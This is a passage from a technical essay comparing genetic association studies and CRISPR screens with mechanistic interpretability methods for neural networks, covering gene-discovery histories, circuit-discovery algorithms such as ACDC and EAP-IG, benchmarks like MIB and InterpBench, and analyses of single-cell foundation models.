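Two other teams identified complement factor H in the same year by searching a narrower area, a region of chromosome 1 that earlier studies of affected families had linked to the disease. Edwards and colleagues (2005), in *Complement factor H polymorphism and age-related macular degeneration*, tested variants in that region in two independent groups of patients and controls and found an association centred on the same amino acid change.

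Hageman, Anderson and colleagues (2005), in *A common haplotype in the complement regulatory gene factor H (HF1/CFH)*, started with the biology. Members of this team had studied drusen, the deposits that form beneath the retina in macular degeneration, for about ten years and had found signs of an active complement system in them. They chose the factor H gene as a candidate because factor H is the main inhibitor of one branch of that system and the gene lies in the region that the family studies had identified. They showed that the protein accumulates in drusen and that common versions of the gene affect disease risk. Their paper appeared less than two months after the other two.

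*A new perspective on AMD pathogenesis* (2026) describes the discoveries of 2005 as several independent GWAS. That description fits the work of Klein and colleagues, but Hageman and colleagues tested this gene because of a specific hypothesis, which was well founded and correct.

The best-known gene for late-onset Alzheimer's disease has a similar history. In 1993, Warren Strittmatter and colleagues found that the protein apolipoprotein E binds to amyloid, the main component of the plaques in patients' brains. Its gene, APOE, is in a region of chromosome 19 that family studies had already linked to the disease. They tested the gene and found that one version, ε4, made up 50% of the copies in patients from 30 affected families, compared with 16% in 91 unrelated controls. Genome-wide scans have since repeatedly confirmed the association.

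For both factor H and apolipoprotein E, laboratory work and family studies independently pointed to the same gene, whereas the case for SLC6A4 rested mainly on how antidepressants work. The two genes also have unusually large effects, so small studies could detect them. If their effects had been as small as the genetic effects in depression, a good biological argument would not have been enough.

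### Five in a hundred million

Geneticists usually accept an association from a GWAS only if its p-value is below 5 in 100 million. This threshold goes back to a 1996 article by Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas, who argued that scans of the whole genome would soon be possible and would detect small effects better than family studies. They assumed ten tests for each of 100,000 genes, or a million tests in total, and divided 0.05 by a million.

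Their count of genes was about five times too high, but the threshold is still used for a different reason. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so tests of nearby variants largely repeat one another. Data from the International HapMap Project, which mapped these patterns in the 2000s, suggested that testing all common variants in people of European ancestry is equivalent to roughly a million independent tests. The number is higher in people of African ancestry, who have more genetic variation, so the usual threshold is somewhat too lenient for them.

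Such a strict threshold requires much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the strongest depression variant, a study needs about 34,100 people at the 0.05 level and about 170,000 at the genome-wide level. Researchers therefore began to combine their data. A study of 16,144 patients with macular degeneration identified 34 places in the genome that affect risk. A later study of 57,290 patients and 364,430 controls confirmed those and found 26 more.

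### From a variant to a mechanism

A GWAS identifies a region of the genome associated with a trait, but it usually doesn't show which variant in the region is responsible, which gene that variant affects, or in which cells. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so dozens of them may be almost equally associated with the trait. By early estimates, more than 90% of disease-associated variants lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Many of these variants probably affect when and where a gene is active, and that gene can be hundreds of thousands of DNA letters away.

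In the best-known example, Timothy Frayling and colleagues found in 2007 that common variants inside the gene FTO were associated with body weight and obesity. Among the 38,759 people they studied, adults with two copies of the risk version weighed about 3 kilograms more on average than those with none. The variants are in a stretch of the gene that the cell removes before making the protein, so they do not change the protein. FTO was still the obvious candidate for the cause, and mice without the gene turned out to be lean.

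Seven years later, Scott Smemo and colleagues found that the region containing the variants physically contacts another gene, IRX3, about half a million letters away. In samples of human brain tissue, the variants were associated with the activity of IRX3 but not of FTO. Mice without IRX3 weighed 25–30% less than normal.

In 2015, Melina Claussnitzer and colleagues proposed that one variant prevents a protein from attaching to the DNA and keeping IRX3 and a neighbouring gene, IRX5, under control. Both genes then become more active in cells that are developing into fat cells, and more of these cells end up storing energy instead of burning it as heat. To test this, the team edited that single DNA letter in a patient's fat cells, and heat production rose sevenfold.

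That experiment is strong evidence of what the variant does in fat cells, but weaker evidence of why people with it weigh more. In a 2008 study of Scottish schoolchildren, those with the risk version ate more energy-rich food and did not appear to burn less energy, which suggests the variant also acts through appetite. The scan gave researchers a starting point, but finding even a partial mechanism took eight more years and quite different experiments. Researchers have not done this work for most of the regions that GWAS have found.

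### Screens that break genes

Some biological screens change genes instead of comparing the versions people already carry. In the classic example, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus searched for the genes that organise the body of a fruit fly larva, whose skin has a regular pattern of segments with rows of tiny hooks. They gave flies a chemical that causes random mutations, bred families that each carried particular mutations, and examined the embryos that died under a microscope. If a mutation had disrupted the pattern, the embryo probably needed the damaged gene to form segments.

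Their 1980 paper described 15 such genes in three groups. Mutations in "gap" genes removed several neighbouring segments, those in "pair-rule" genes removed parts of every other segment, and those in "segment polarity" genes disrupted the pattern within each segment. The groups suggested that the embryo divides itself in stages, first into broad regions and then into finer ones. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus could draw this conclusion before anyone knew what most of the genes' proteins did.

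Biologists worked out the mechanism over the following decades. Eleven of the 15 genes code for proteins that switch other genes on or off. In the segment polarity group, the gene hedgehog codes for a signal that cells send to their neighbours, patched for the receptor that detects it, and cubitus interruptus for a protein that acts on the cell's DNA in response. Biologists later found related genes active in vertebrates, including humans.

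Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus didn't choose any of these genes in advance, but they did hypothesize that particular genes control the pattern and that breaking one would leave a visible defect in the larva's skin. This hypothesis limited what they could find. For instance, if the mother supplies a gene's product in the egg, an embryo with a broken copy of the gene can look normal, so they needed separate screens to find such genes.

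CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, allows a similar search in human cells. In 2014, Ophir Shalem, Neville Sanjana and colleagues used it to look for genes whose loss protects melanoma cells from the cancer drug vemurafenib. They made 64,751 short guide molecules, each directing a cutting enzyme to one of 18,080 genes. A virus delivered the guides at random, usually one to a cell, and many of the targeted genes stopped working because the cells repaired the cuts imperfectly. The team then treated the cells with the drug and counted the guides in the survivors. If a gene's guides had become more common, its loss had probably helped cells survive. Two of the strongest hits, NF1 and MED12, were already known to affect resistance, which suggested that the method worked. Others, including NF2 and CUL3, were new.

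These screens support causal claims that an association can't. A variant may be associated with a disease only because people inherit it together with the variant that affects risk, or because it is more common in a group whose risk is higher for other reasons. For example, in a population that includes people from East Asia and Europe, any variant more common in East Asia will be associated with using chopsticks. GWAS results are better evidence than most correlations, because researchers adjust for ancestry and a disease can't change the variants a person inherited, but they usually can't pick out one gene.

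In the CRISPR screen, the researchers chose which genes to break, and each cell received a guide at random. Other differences between the cells therefore can't explain why one guide became more common than another, except by luck. The main remaining worry is that a guide also cuts the DNA in the wrong place. The team used three or four different guides for most genes, and guides that cut in different wrong places are unlikely to produce the same result.

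Interventions have their own limits. Removing a gene completely is a much bigger change than most natural variants, and a cell in a dish may not behave as it would in a patient. If another gene can compensate for the missing one, the screen will miss both. Even a clear result shows only that losing the gene changes the outcome, so researchers still have to find the steps in between.

### Hypotheses first or data first?

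In 2010, ten years after the announcement of the first draft of the human genome, *Nature* published a pair of opinion articles on whether biology should start with hypotheses or with data. Association studies had disappointed many people by then. *The human genome at ten* (2010), an editorial in the same issue, described their success in linking common variants to common diseases as limited.

The cancer biologist Robert Weinberg argued in "Hypotheses first" that small, hypothesis-driven projects had produced new ideas for half a century, while sequencing tumour genomes had cost a great deal and led to only modest discoveries. His main concern was money. He asked whether one large project was worth the loss of 20 or 30 small ones, and feared that young researchers would leave biology if they could not get funding for a small laboratory.

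Weinberg made an exception for screens that switch off large numbers of genes to find the ones that drive cancer. He described these as a mix of old and new ways of working, because researchers don't know which genes they will find but have clear hypotheses about the effects they are looking for. He called this approach "remarkably productive". So he was objecting to collecting data without a clear question, and he seems to accept a broad hypothesis if it has a well-defined test.

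Todd Golub, a cancer genomics researcher, took the opposite side in "Data first". According to Cottenie's summary in *hypotheses or data first*, Golub argued that large-scale data collection had led to breakthroughs that hypothesis-driven research could not have produced.

The gene IDH1, which Weinberg listed among the modest results of tumour sequencing, is good evidence for Golub's view. In 2008, researchers sequenced more than 20,000 genes in 22 brain tumours and found mutations in IDH1, which codes for a metabolic enzyme that few people had connected with cancer. Other researchers then found that the mutated enzyme makes a chemical that disrupts the cell's development, and patients now receive drugs that block the enzyme. Weinberg's list also included BRAF, the target of vemurafenib, which reached patients in 2011. The sequencing projects look more worthwhile now than in 2010, but developing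 these treatments also took the kind of focused experiments that Weinberg was defending.

It is harder to show that specific guesses could not have led to the same discoveries. Factor H is a counterexample, since Hageman and colleagues found it with a hypothesis they had developed without a genome-wide scan. The claim is more convincing for IDH1 because nobody seems to have had a comparable reason to examine it.

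The philosopher Anya Plutynski disputes this contrast. She studied the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American project that catalogued mutations in many kinds of tumour, and argues that even this work depended on hypotheses, because researchers need at least tentative ideas about what kinds of thing exist before they can collect and organise data about them. Researchers running a GWAS of depression likewise have to decide who counts as having it and assume that common variants matter.

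Ratti (2015), in *Big Data Biology*, describes two ways that large studies contribute to the search for mechanisms. In some, researchers start with a very long list of possible hypotheses, use the data to discard most of them, and rank the rest for detailed experiments. Others are exploratory and provide generalisations that help with the ranking. In Ratti's view, neither kind replaces the traditional work of finding out how a mechanism operates.

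In the macular degeneration research, Klein and colleagues narrowed 116,204 variants to one gene, then searched that gene for a change that could affect the protein. In the obesity research, the scan narrowed the genome to one region. The associated variants were in FTO, but the gene most likely to explain the result was IRX3, which lies outside FTO. A researcher who considered only FTO would have ruled out IRX3 too early.

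Ruling out an effect also requires a test that would have detected it. The study by Border and colleagues was large enough to rule out the effects earlier papers had claimed for 5-HTTLPR, but not an effect of a fraction of a percent. When a variant misses the threshold in a GWAS, researchers can rule out a large effect, but a small one may still show up in a larger sample.

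## How well does the comparison with biological screens fit neural networks?

Nearly everyone's DNA has the same layout, so geneticists can compare variants at the same position across hundreds of thousands of people. Neural networks have no such common layout, but researchers can read and alter them far more easily than they can a living cell. Lessons from biology therefore apply better to some searches inside networks than to others.

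### Who has drawn the comparison

Few publications compare a search inside a network with a genetic screen in any detail. The most explicit comparison is by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*. They divided the weight matrices of two language models, Llama 2 7B and Zephyr, into squares of 64 by 64 numbers and "mutated" one square at a time by setting all its numbers to zero, or to the largest or smallest value in the matrix. Following geneticists, they called any change in the model's output a phenotype, and a mutation with no effect silent.

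Most of the mutations that changed the output had only weak effects, such as altering one answer out of 21 in a multiple-choice test. A few made Zephyr respond to a prompt about the life cycle of fruit flies with a poem or a dialogue. The harmful mutations clustered in certain columns, often the same ones in many layers. This clustering shows where the models are sensitive, but not what those columns do. In models like these, a few entries of the residual stream hold very large values, so damage to the weights that multiply them could be harmful whatever those values represent.

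An earlier paper, *Deciphering gene regulation from gene expression dynamics using deep neural network* (2018), blocked the influence of one gene on another inside a network that modelled gene regulation, and likened this to mutagenesis. It also blocked each remaining link in turn, retrained the network each time, kept the version that worked best, and repeated this until it reached a minimal circuit. The comparison is closer here because the network's variables already stood for genes.

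Other comparisons are loose metaphors. Olsson and colleagues called ablating an attention head "loosely similar" to knocking out a gene. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that leading researchers have described mechanistic interpretability as the neuroscience of artificial neural networks. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Chris Olah compared neurons that respond to several unrelated things with genes that have several unrelated effects, and features that recur across networks with convergent evolution. He warned that these analogies were speculative. None of these comparisons implies that screening a network should work as well as screening a genome, and no one seems to have published a comparison between a circuit search and a GWAS.

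### Matching the parts

| Genetics | Neural network | Source of the match | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | An altered block of weights or an ablated head | Hu and colleagues for weights; Olsson and colleagues, loosely, for heads | The researcher creates the variation |
| Trait | A behaviour | Hu and colleagues | The result depends on the prompts and the measure |
| Individual | A prompt or a training run | Extrapolation | Prompts share all their weights; separate training runs have no matching positions |
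| Population | A set of prompts or a family of models | Extrapolation | Researchers write the prompts, and families of models are small |

The match between biological traits and network behaviours has the most support. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) also defines a classifier's phenotype as its input-output behaviour. But whether a screen detects a mutation's effect can depend on which behaviour it tests. Hu and colleagues found mutations in one of Zephyr's matrices that disrupted its descriptions of fruit flies, Newton and a cancer-related protein, but no mutation in that matrix changed any of its multiple-choice answers.

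It is harder to say what corresponds to an individual. In a GWAS, people differ in both their variants and their traits. When one model processes many prompts, the weights stay the same and only the activations vary. A researcher could treat active features as variants and look for features that are more common when the model behaves in a certain way. But while a person's variants are fixed before the trait develops, the prompt affects both the features and the behaviour, so many features will be associated with the behaviour without contributing to it.

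Separate training runs are closer to separate people, but their neurons don't line up. An MLP layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are its weight matrices (leaving out constant terms) and σ is the nonlinear function. For any matrix P that reorders the neurons,

W₂σ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ)σ(PW₁x)

so the reordered layer does exactly the same thing. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and nothing in the layer's function favours one order over another. *TensorMutation* (2026), which learns how changes to a model's training program affect its weights, has to compare neurons one by one. To make this possible, its developers keep the neurons of the original and the altered model in the same order and check that they correspond.

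Researchers can instead match neurons by their activity, as they did in the search for universal neurons, but few neurons in that search had close counterparts. The search also covered only five models, which is far too few for an association study. If two of the five had some behaviour, a feature present in two models chosen at random would have a one in ten chance of matching the behaviour perfectly. Even a perfect match would therefore not meet the 0.05 threshold for a single test, before any correction for the number of features.

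A screen of one model's components seems closer to a CRISPR screen, which starts with nearly identical cells and breaks one gene in each. A copy of the model with one head ablated corresponds to a cell, and the prompts correspond to the conditions in which the cells grow. This comparison is another extrapolation, but it explains how researchers can learn about causes without a population of models. However many prompts they use, the results may hold only for that model, just as a result from one line of melanoma cells may not hold for another.

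### Exact and repeatable experiments

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists the practical advantages of studying neural networks over brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without measurement noise. They know every connection and its strength, and can remove or edit any of them. Different teams can also study the same network, whereas neuroscientists working on different animals can't study the same neuron.

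Exhaustive screens of neural networks can be fast. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, switched off 4,065 features in one layer of Geneformer, one at a time, and measured the effects on three later layers in 17.7 hours. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million human cells. CRISPR screens are less reliable because some guides fail to disable their gene and others cut in the wrong place.

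Even an exact intervention can be hard to interpret. The search method in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) begins by knocking out each attention head individually, but this removes slightly different things in different models. In GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models, it also removes a constant that the head adds at every position, while in Qwen3.5 it removes an output that a separate gate has already scaled. Some knockouts changed the probability of the target answer by less than one in a million. The method ranks those heads by their location in the model, so their ranks give no information about what they do.

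The type of damage also affects how many hits a screen finds. Hu and colleagues found that setting weights to the largest or smallest value usually changed the output several orders of magnitude more often than setting them to zero. We can't infer from either rate alone what share of the weights matters in the undamaged model.

### Units and overlap

Interpretability researchers have no agreed basic unit to screen, whereas geneticists agree on the individual bases of DNA even though they may disagree about where a gene begins and ends. Interpretability screens can test weights, neurons, attention heads or learned features, and the choice can affect both the number of tests and what counts as a hit. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent study of subject-verb agreement in which circuits built from neurons were about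 as small and as faithful as circuits built from a sparse autoencoder's features. Size and faithfulness therefore don't settle which unit is better.

When features are correlated, it is hard to tell which one matters, and the same problem arises with neighbouring genetic variants that people inherit together. The problem is worse in bacteria, whose variants are often linked across large parts of the genome. *Whole-Genome Phenotype Prediction with Machine Learning* (2025) warns that SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction, will therefore highlight some variants that have no effect on the trait. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2024) says such methods are hard to assess because nobody knows all the causes of a real trait.

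Features inside a network can be correlated in the same way. In ordinary text, features for Paris and France are often active together, so both may be associated with a prediction that depends on only one of them. Researchers can test which one it depends on by writing prompts that mention Paris without France, or the reverse, or by switching off one of the features. These experiments are much easier than changing a person's DNA.

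However, features can overlap in the activations as well as in the data. Editing one DNA letter leaves its neighbour unchanged, but removing one direction from a network's activations can remove part of another. If the angle between two features' directions is θ, deleting everything along the first removes a fraction cos²θ of the second feature's strength along its own direction, so perpendicular features are unaffected. Neighbouring weekdays are about 51 degrees apart in the plane of their circle, so deleting Monday's direction would remove about 40% of Tuesday's strength within that plane. An ablation that seems to show the model uses Monday could therefore partly reflect damage to Tuesday.

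### Many small effects

Some traits depend on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, and a network's behaviour may likewise depend on many components that each contribute a little. Interpretability researchers can detect small effects by testing more prompts, much as geneticists do by studying more people.

Geneticists can often make a useful prediction by adding up the effects of many variants. This is riskier in a neural network because removing one part can change the effects of the others. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out one attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B, the effect of another attention layer increased. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might cause the similar behaviour of backup heads in GPT-2, but Chinchilla was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be necessary for self-repair, although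 it could still contribute in GPT-2.

Kendiukhov switched off related features together in Geneformer to test how their effects combine. On average, the effect of removing two features was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and the effect of removing three was 0.59 times the sum. He interprets this as redundancy, and as evidence that the model has no logical operations that need several of these features at once.

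Kendiukhov's ratios of joint effect to summed individual effects are below 1, which looks more like features that depend on a common step than like backup copies. If two components can each produce an output on their own, removing one does nothing but removing both eliminates the output, so the joint effect is greater than the sum. If the output needs both components, removing either eliminates it and removing the other adds nothing, so the joint effect is half the sum. The low ratios could also reflect a floor, because a later feature that is already off can't fall any further. Kendiukhov tested only eight sets of three features, out of about 11 billion possible sets in that layer.

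His exhaustive map has a more basic problem with chance findings. He used only 20 cells, and counted a link between two features if switching off the first changed the second by more than half a standard deviation on average, and in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. If the changes vary normally around zero, almost 4% of pairs with no real average effect would pass the first test, and perhaps half of those would pass the second. The typical feature had 284 of roughly 13,750 possible links, or about 2%, so chance could explain many of them. The true number of false links may be lower, because many features are inactive and can't vary in this way. Chance is much less likely to explain the 2,138 links of the most connected feature.

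Kendiukhov describes a small number of highly connected "hubs" as bottlenecks, but the 72 features with more than 1,000 links each had only 5% to 11% of all links. This part of the map looks more like a trait with many small causes than one with a few large ones.

The exhaustive search does show that tracing only familiar candidates can miss highly connected features. An earlier study had traced only features with good biological labels, but eight of the 20 most connected features in the exhaustive search had no label. Unlabelled features weren't especially likely to be hubs, since they made up 46% of all the features traced. Kendiukhov compares the bias from tracing only labelled features to "study bias" in biology, where databases contain more interactions for well-known genes because researchers study those genes more.

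### A check against CRISPR data

With models of cells, researchers can compare a network's internal structure with experiments on the real system. Kendiukhov (2026), *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, makes this comparison for Geneformer. The study also covers scGPT, the single-cell model whose attention heads AI agents had searched. Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT.

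To label a feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they overlapped with known biological groups more than expected by chance. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's received at least one label, such as cell division or DNA repair. Switching off 50 well-labelled features in Geneformer usually affected predictions for the relevant genes more than for others, with a median ratio of 2.36. The same test on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, but it used a placeholder value for every gene's activity, so the result is weak evidence about scGPT.

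The study also reports that standard linear analysis misses 99.8% of Geneformer's features, but this figure largely reflects how the comparison was set up. Kendiukhov compared about 4,600 features per layer with only 50 directions from the linear analysis. The features are nearly perpendicular, so each direction could closely match at most about two of them. At least 98% of the features would therefore have gone unmatched, whatever they represented.

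For the outside check, Kendiukhov gave Geneformer data from cells in which researchers had suppressed one of 100 genes using CRISPRi, a version of CRISPR that reduces a gene's activity without cutting the DNA. At least one feature changed for 92 of these genes. A stricter test covered 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned which genes they control, suppressing one should mainly change features related to its known targets. This happened for only three of the 48 (6.2%), well below the study's 30% criterion for success.

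Training the autoencoder on a wider range of cells raised the number to five, but the five included none of the original three. This makes it doubtful that even the successes are real. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself, which is plausible, but the test could have missed some regulatory knowledge because it used only 20 cells for each gene and an incomplete database of known targets.

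In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined how features affect one another in two such models and found 96,892 links across several sets of cells. The models had 1,142 links between the same pairs of biological processes, compared with about 107 expected by chance. This is reasonable evidence that the models learned some of the same biological organisation.

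He used the links to predict how suppressing one gene would change another, and compared the predictions with CRISPRi results for 282,250 pairs of genes. The predicted direction was right in 56.4% of pairs, and the correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was 0.038. For 36 of the 599 suppressed genes, the genes that responded were over-represented among the predicted targets at the uncorrected 0.05 level. About 30 would pass that test by chance.

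Even 56.4% may overstate how much the models have learned about particular genes. Kendiukhov compares it with 50%, which is the right baseline only if increases and decreases are equally common in either the predictions or the measurements. In the main Geneformer analysis, about 80% of links were decreases. If 60% of the measured responses were also decreases, randomly predicting a decrease 80% of the time would be right 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

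The links may still describe the models correctly despite these results. Kendiukhov changed one feature and measured what happened to others, so he was testing causes inside the network. But a cause inside the network may correspond to only an association in a cell. Suppose gene C controls both A and B, so their activity rises and falls together. A model can learn to predict B from A. Switching off its feature for A will then change its prediction for B, even though suppressing A in a real cell would do nothing to B.

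Geneformer and scGPT were trained on observations of cells rather than on experiments that changed particular genes, so their training did little to teach them the difference between causation and correlation. Breaking parts of a network can show how it makes its predictions, but it can't add causal information that the network never learned. This is a problem when researchers use a network's internal structure as evidence about the world, but not when they study the network itself, for example to explain how GPT-2 completes a sentence.

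### Interpretability and screening at equal cost

If researchers use these models to find biological mechanisms, they need to know whether studying the models' internals works better than running ordinary experiments. A proposal from August 2026 is to compare the hypotheses produced by interpretability, ordinary biological screening, and statistical methods that need no access to a model's internals, giving each approach the same computing power, researcher time and laboratory money. It is a research question and has no results yet.

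A better list of candidate genes may not be worth what it costs to make. Suppose 2% of genes affect some trait, and a laboratory can afford to test 300 genes. If it picks them at random, it should find about six that affect the trait. Now suppose interpretability produces a list in which 6% of genes affect the trait, but making the list uses two thirds of the budget. The laboratory can then test only 100 genes, and should again find about six. The result also depends on whether the budget includes the cost of training the model, which many later projects could share.

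Interpretability would probably offer little advantage where experiments are already cheap. The CRISPR screen for drug resistance tested 18,080 genes together, so researchers had little need to narrow the list beforehand. But those genes form about 163 million pairs, and testing every pair would cost far more. A model that could identify promising pairs would be more useful there, provided it had learned which genes affect one another and not just which are active together.

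## Which approach finds the mechanism when the answer is already known?

To compare two search methods fairly, we need to know which one found the right mechanism. Researchers don't know the mechanisms of an ordinary language model in advance, so they usually rely on indirect measures such as faithfulness, which very different circuits can score well on. If they study a system whose mechanisms they already know, they can check each method's results directly and count its false hits and misses.

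### A chip with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this with the standard methods of neuroscience. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Atari's early games console used an almost identical version. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the cycle in which it reads and carries out instructions. Jonas and Kording used an accurate simulation of its 3,510 transistors, so they could measure or disable any part of it. They treated three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

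In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors perform simple functions, such as adding two digits, and have no special connection with any game, so Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

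An earlier analysis had grouped the chip's transistors by their wiring. It found some real structure, such as a group that stores the chip's state, but didn't explain how the chip processes instructions. Jonas and Kording reached a similar conclusion about the other methods they tried, including recordings from single transistors and from the whole device.

The simulation provided as much data as anyone could want, so a lack of data can't explain these failures. The screen seems to have failed because its signature, stopping Donkey Kong, isn't specific to any kind of mechanism. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. A mechanism-class hypothesis might also have helped. Someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for groups of transistors whose outputs match the sum and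 carry of two binary digits, but they would have needed to have the idea of an adder already.

### Building networks with known mechanisms

*Tracr* (2023) introduced the compiler that produced the hand-coded circuits Shi and colleagues tested. It turns a program written by a person into a network, so researchers know what every part of the network does and can check whether a search method recovers the program. They can also replace part of a trained network with a compiled part to check whether they understood the part they removed. The compiler handles only some programs, its networks are less efficient and less realistic than trained ones, and it is unlikely to be used to compile a full language model.

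*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits. Its developers start with a program and assign each step to a part of the network. During training, they swap activations between inputs and penalise the network if its output doesn't match the program's after the same swap. They also penalise any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. The weights come from ordinary training methods, but people chose the circuit.

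A third option is to train a hidden behaviour into a larger model and ask other people to find it. This resembles a real investigation more closely. The people who trained the model can judge whether someone has identified the behaviour, but they may not know which parts of the network produce it.

### Automated circuit discovery

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated one of the most laborious steps in finding a circuit, which is deciding what connections to keep. Their algorithm, ACDC, begins with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming connections one at a time by giving them activations from an altered input. It removes a connection permanently if

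D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ

G stands for the full model's predictions and H for those of the circuit at that stage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of predictions differs from another. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit that Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found by hand, whereas 68 connections chosen at random would on average include fewer than one from that circuit. But the version of the circuit that Conmy and colleagues used for comparison has 262 connections, so ACDC recovered only 26% of them.

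Some of the 194 missing connections may not matter, because Conmy and colleagues wrote out the circuit by linking every member of one group of components to every member of the next, whether or not each link had an effect. Shi and colleagues later removed about half of the greater-than circuit's connections without losing much faithfulness. ACDC also found all five types of component in the circuit, so it recovered the general outline better than it recovered the full list of connections.

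On the IOI task, ACDC selected nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. It missed the negative name movers, which work against the right answer. At a much lower threshold it found them, but it also selected several heads outside that list. We can't say whether these extra heads are mistakes, because the circuit found by hand is itself a hypothesis. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones.

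Conmy and colleagues knew the correct circuits for two networks compiled with Tracr. ACDC recovered both perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. When it used activations from other inputs instead, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.20 for the network that reverses a sequence, and from 1.00 to 0.68 for the one that computes proportions. Yet Conmy and colleagues, like Redwood Research, prefer to use activations from other inputs for trained models.

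### Newer search methods

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every connection it tests, so most newer methods estimate each connection's effect from gradients. EAP-IG, one of the most popular, averages the gradients at several points between the original input and the altered one, which gives a better estimate than a single gradient.

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, compares such methods on four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only for tasks that each model can do. For a circuit C, a model N and a model ∅ with every component ablated, it defines faithfulness as

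f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the scores for the right answer and for the answer to the altered input. A perfect circuit has f = 1. The benchmark measures f at several circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and averages its distance from 1. This avoids judging a method by one arbitrary threshold.

These scores show how well circuits reproduce a model's behaviour, not whether they match its true mechanism. To test the latter, the benchmark's developers used the InterpBench approach to train one additional model with a known IOI circuit:

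| Method | Average gap, GPT-2 IOI (0 is best) | Average gap, Qwen IOI (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Single gradient, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

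Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. The developers suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. They also point out that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. The single-gradient method had poor faithfulness in GPT-2 but recovered the known circuit well. These results are a reason not to treat a high faithfulness score as proof that a method has found the right parts, though they don't prove that faithfulness is misleading, since the last column comes from a different and much smaller model.

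Comparisons between ACDC and EAP-IG are also inconsistent. *InterpBench*, which uses models whose true circuits are known, found no statistically significant difference between them. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that on Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. They explain that methods like EAP-IG rank connections separately, so the highest-ranked ones may not form a working circuit.

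Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They work at Lexsi Labs, which released the CircuitKIT toolkit. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. EAP-IG recovered nine of the heads and ACDC only two. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor result to their set-up, which converted its list of connections into a fixed number of components. The best method therefore depends partly on whether the comparison counts connections or whole components.

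Another method in the CircuitKIT comparison found none of the 15 heads, yet its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the two faithfulness tests. Twelve of the 15 components it selected were MLP layers. This may not be an error, because the answer key lists only heads, so even an important MLP layer wouldn't count as correct.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on *MIB*. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another repeated its search on resampled data and discarded connections that helped the model in some samples and harmed it in others.

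The improvements in faithfulness were small where the older methods already did well. On IOI in GPT-2, the best entry had an average gap of 0.02, the same as exact patching. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the resampling team did much worse than the older methods, with a gap of 0.45 against 0.09 for the best older method. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. They report no scores on the known circuit for any of the new methods, so we can't tell whether these methods are better at finding a mechanism that is really there.

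### When the method knows which variable to find

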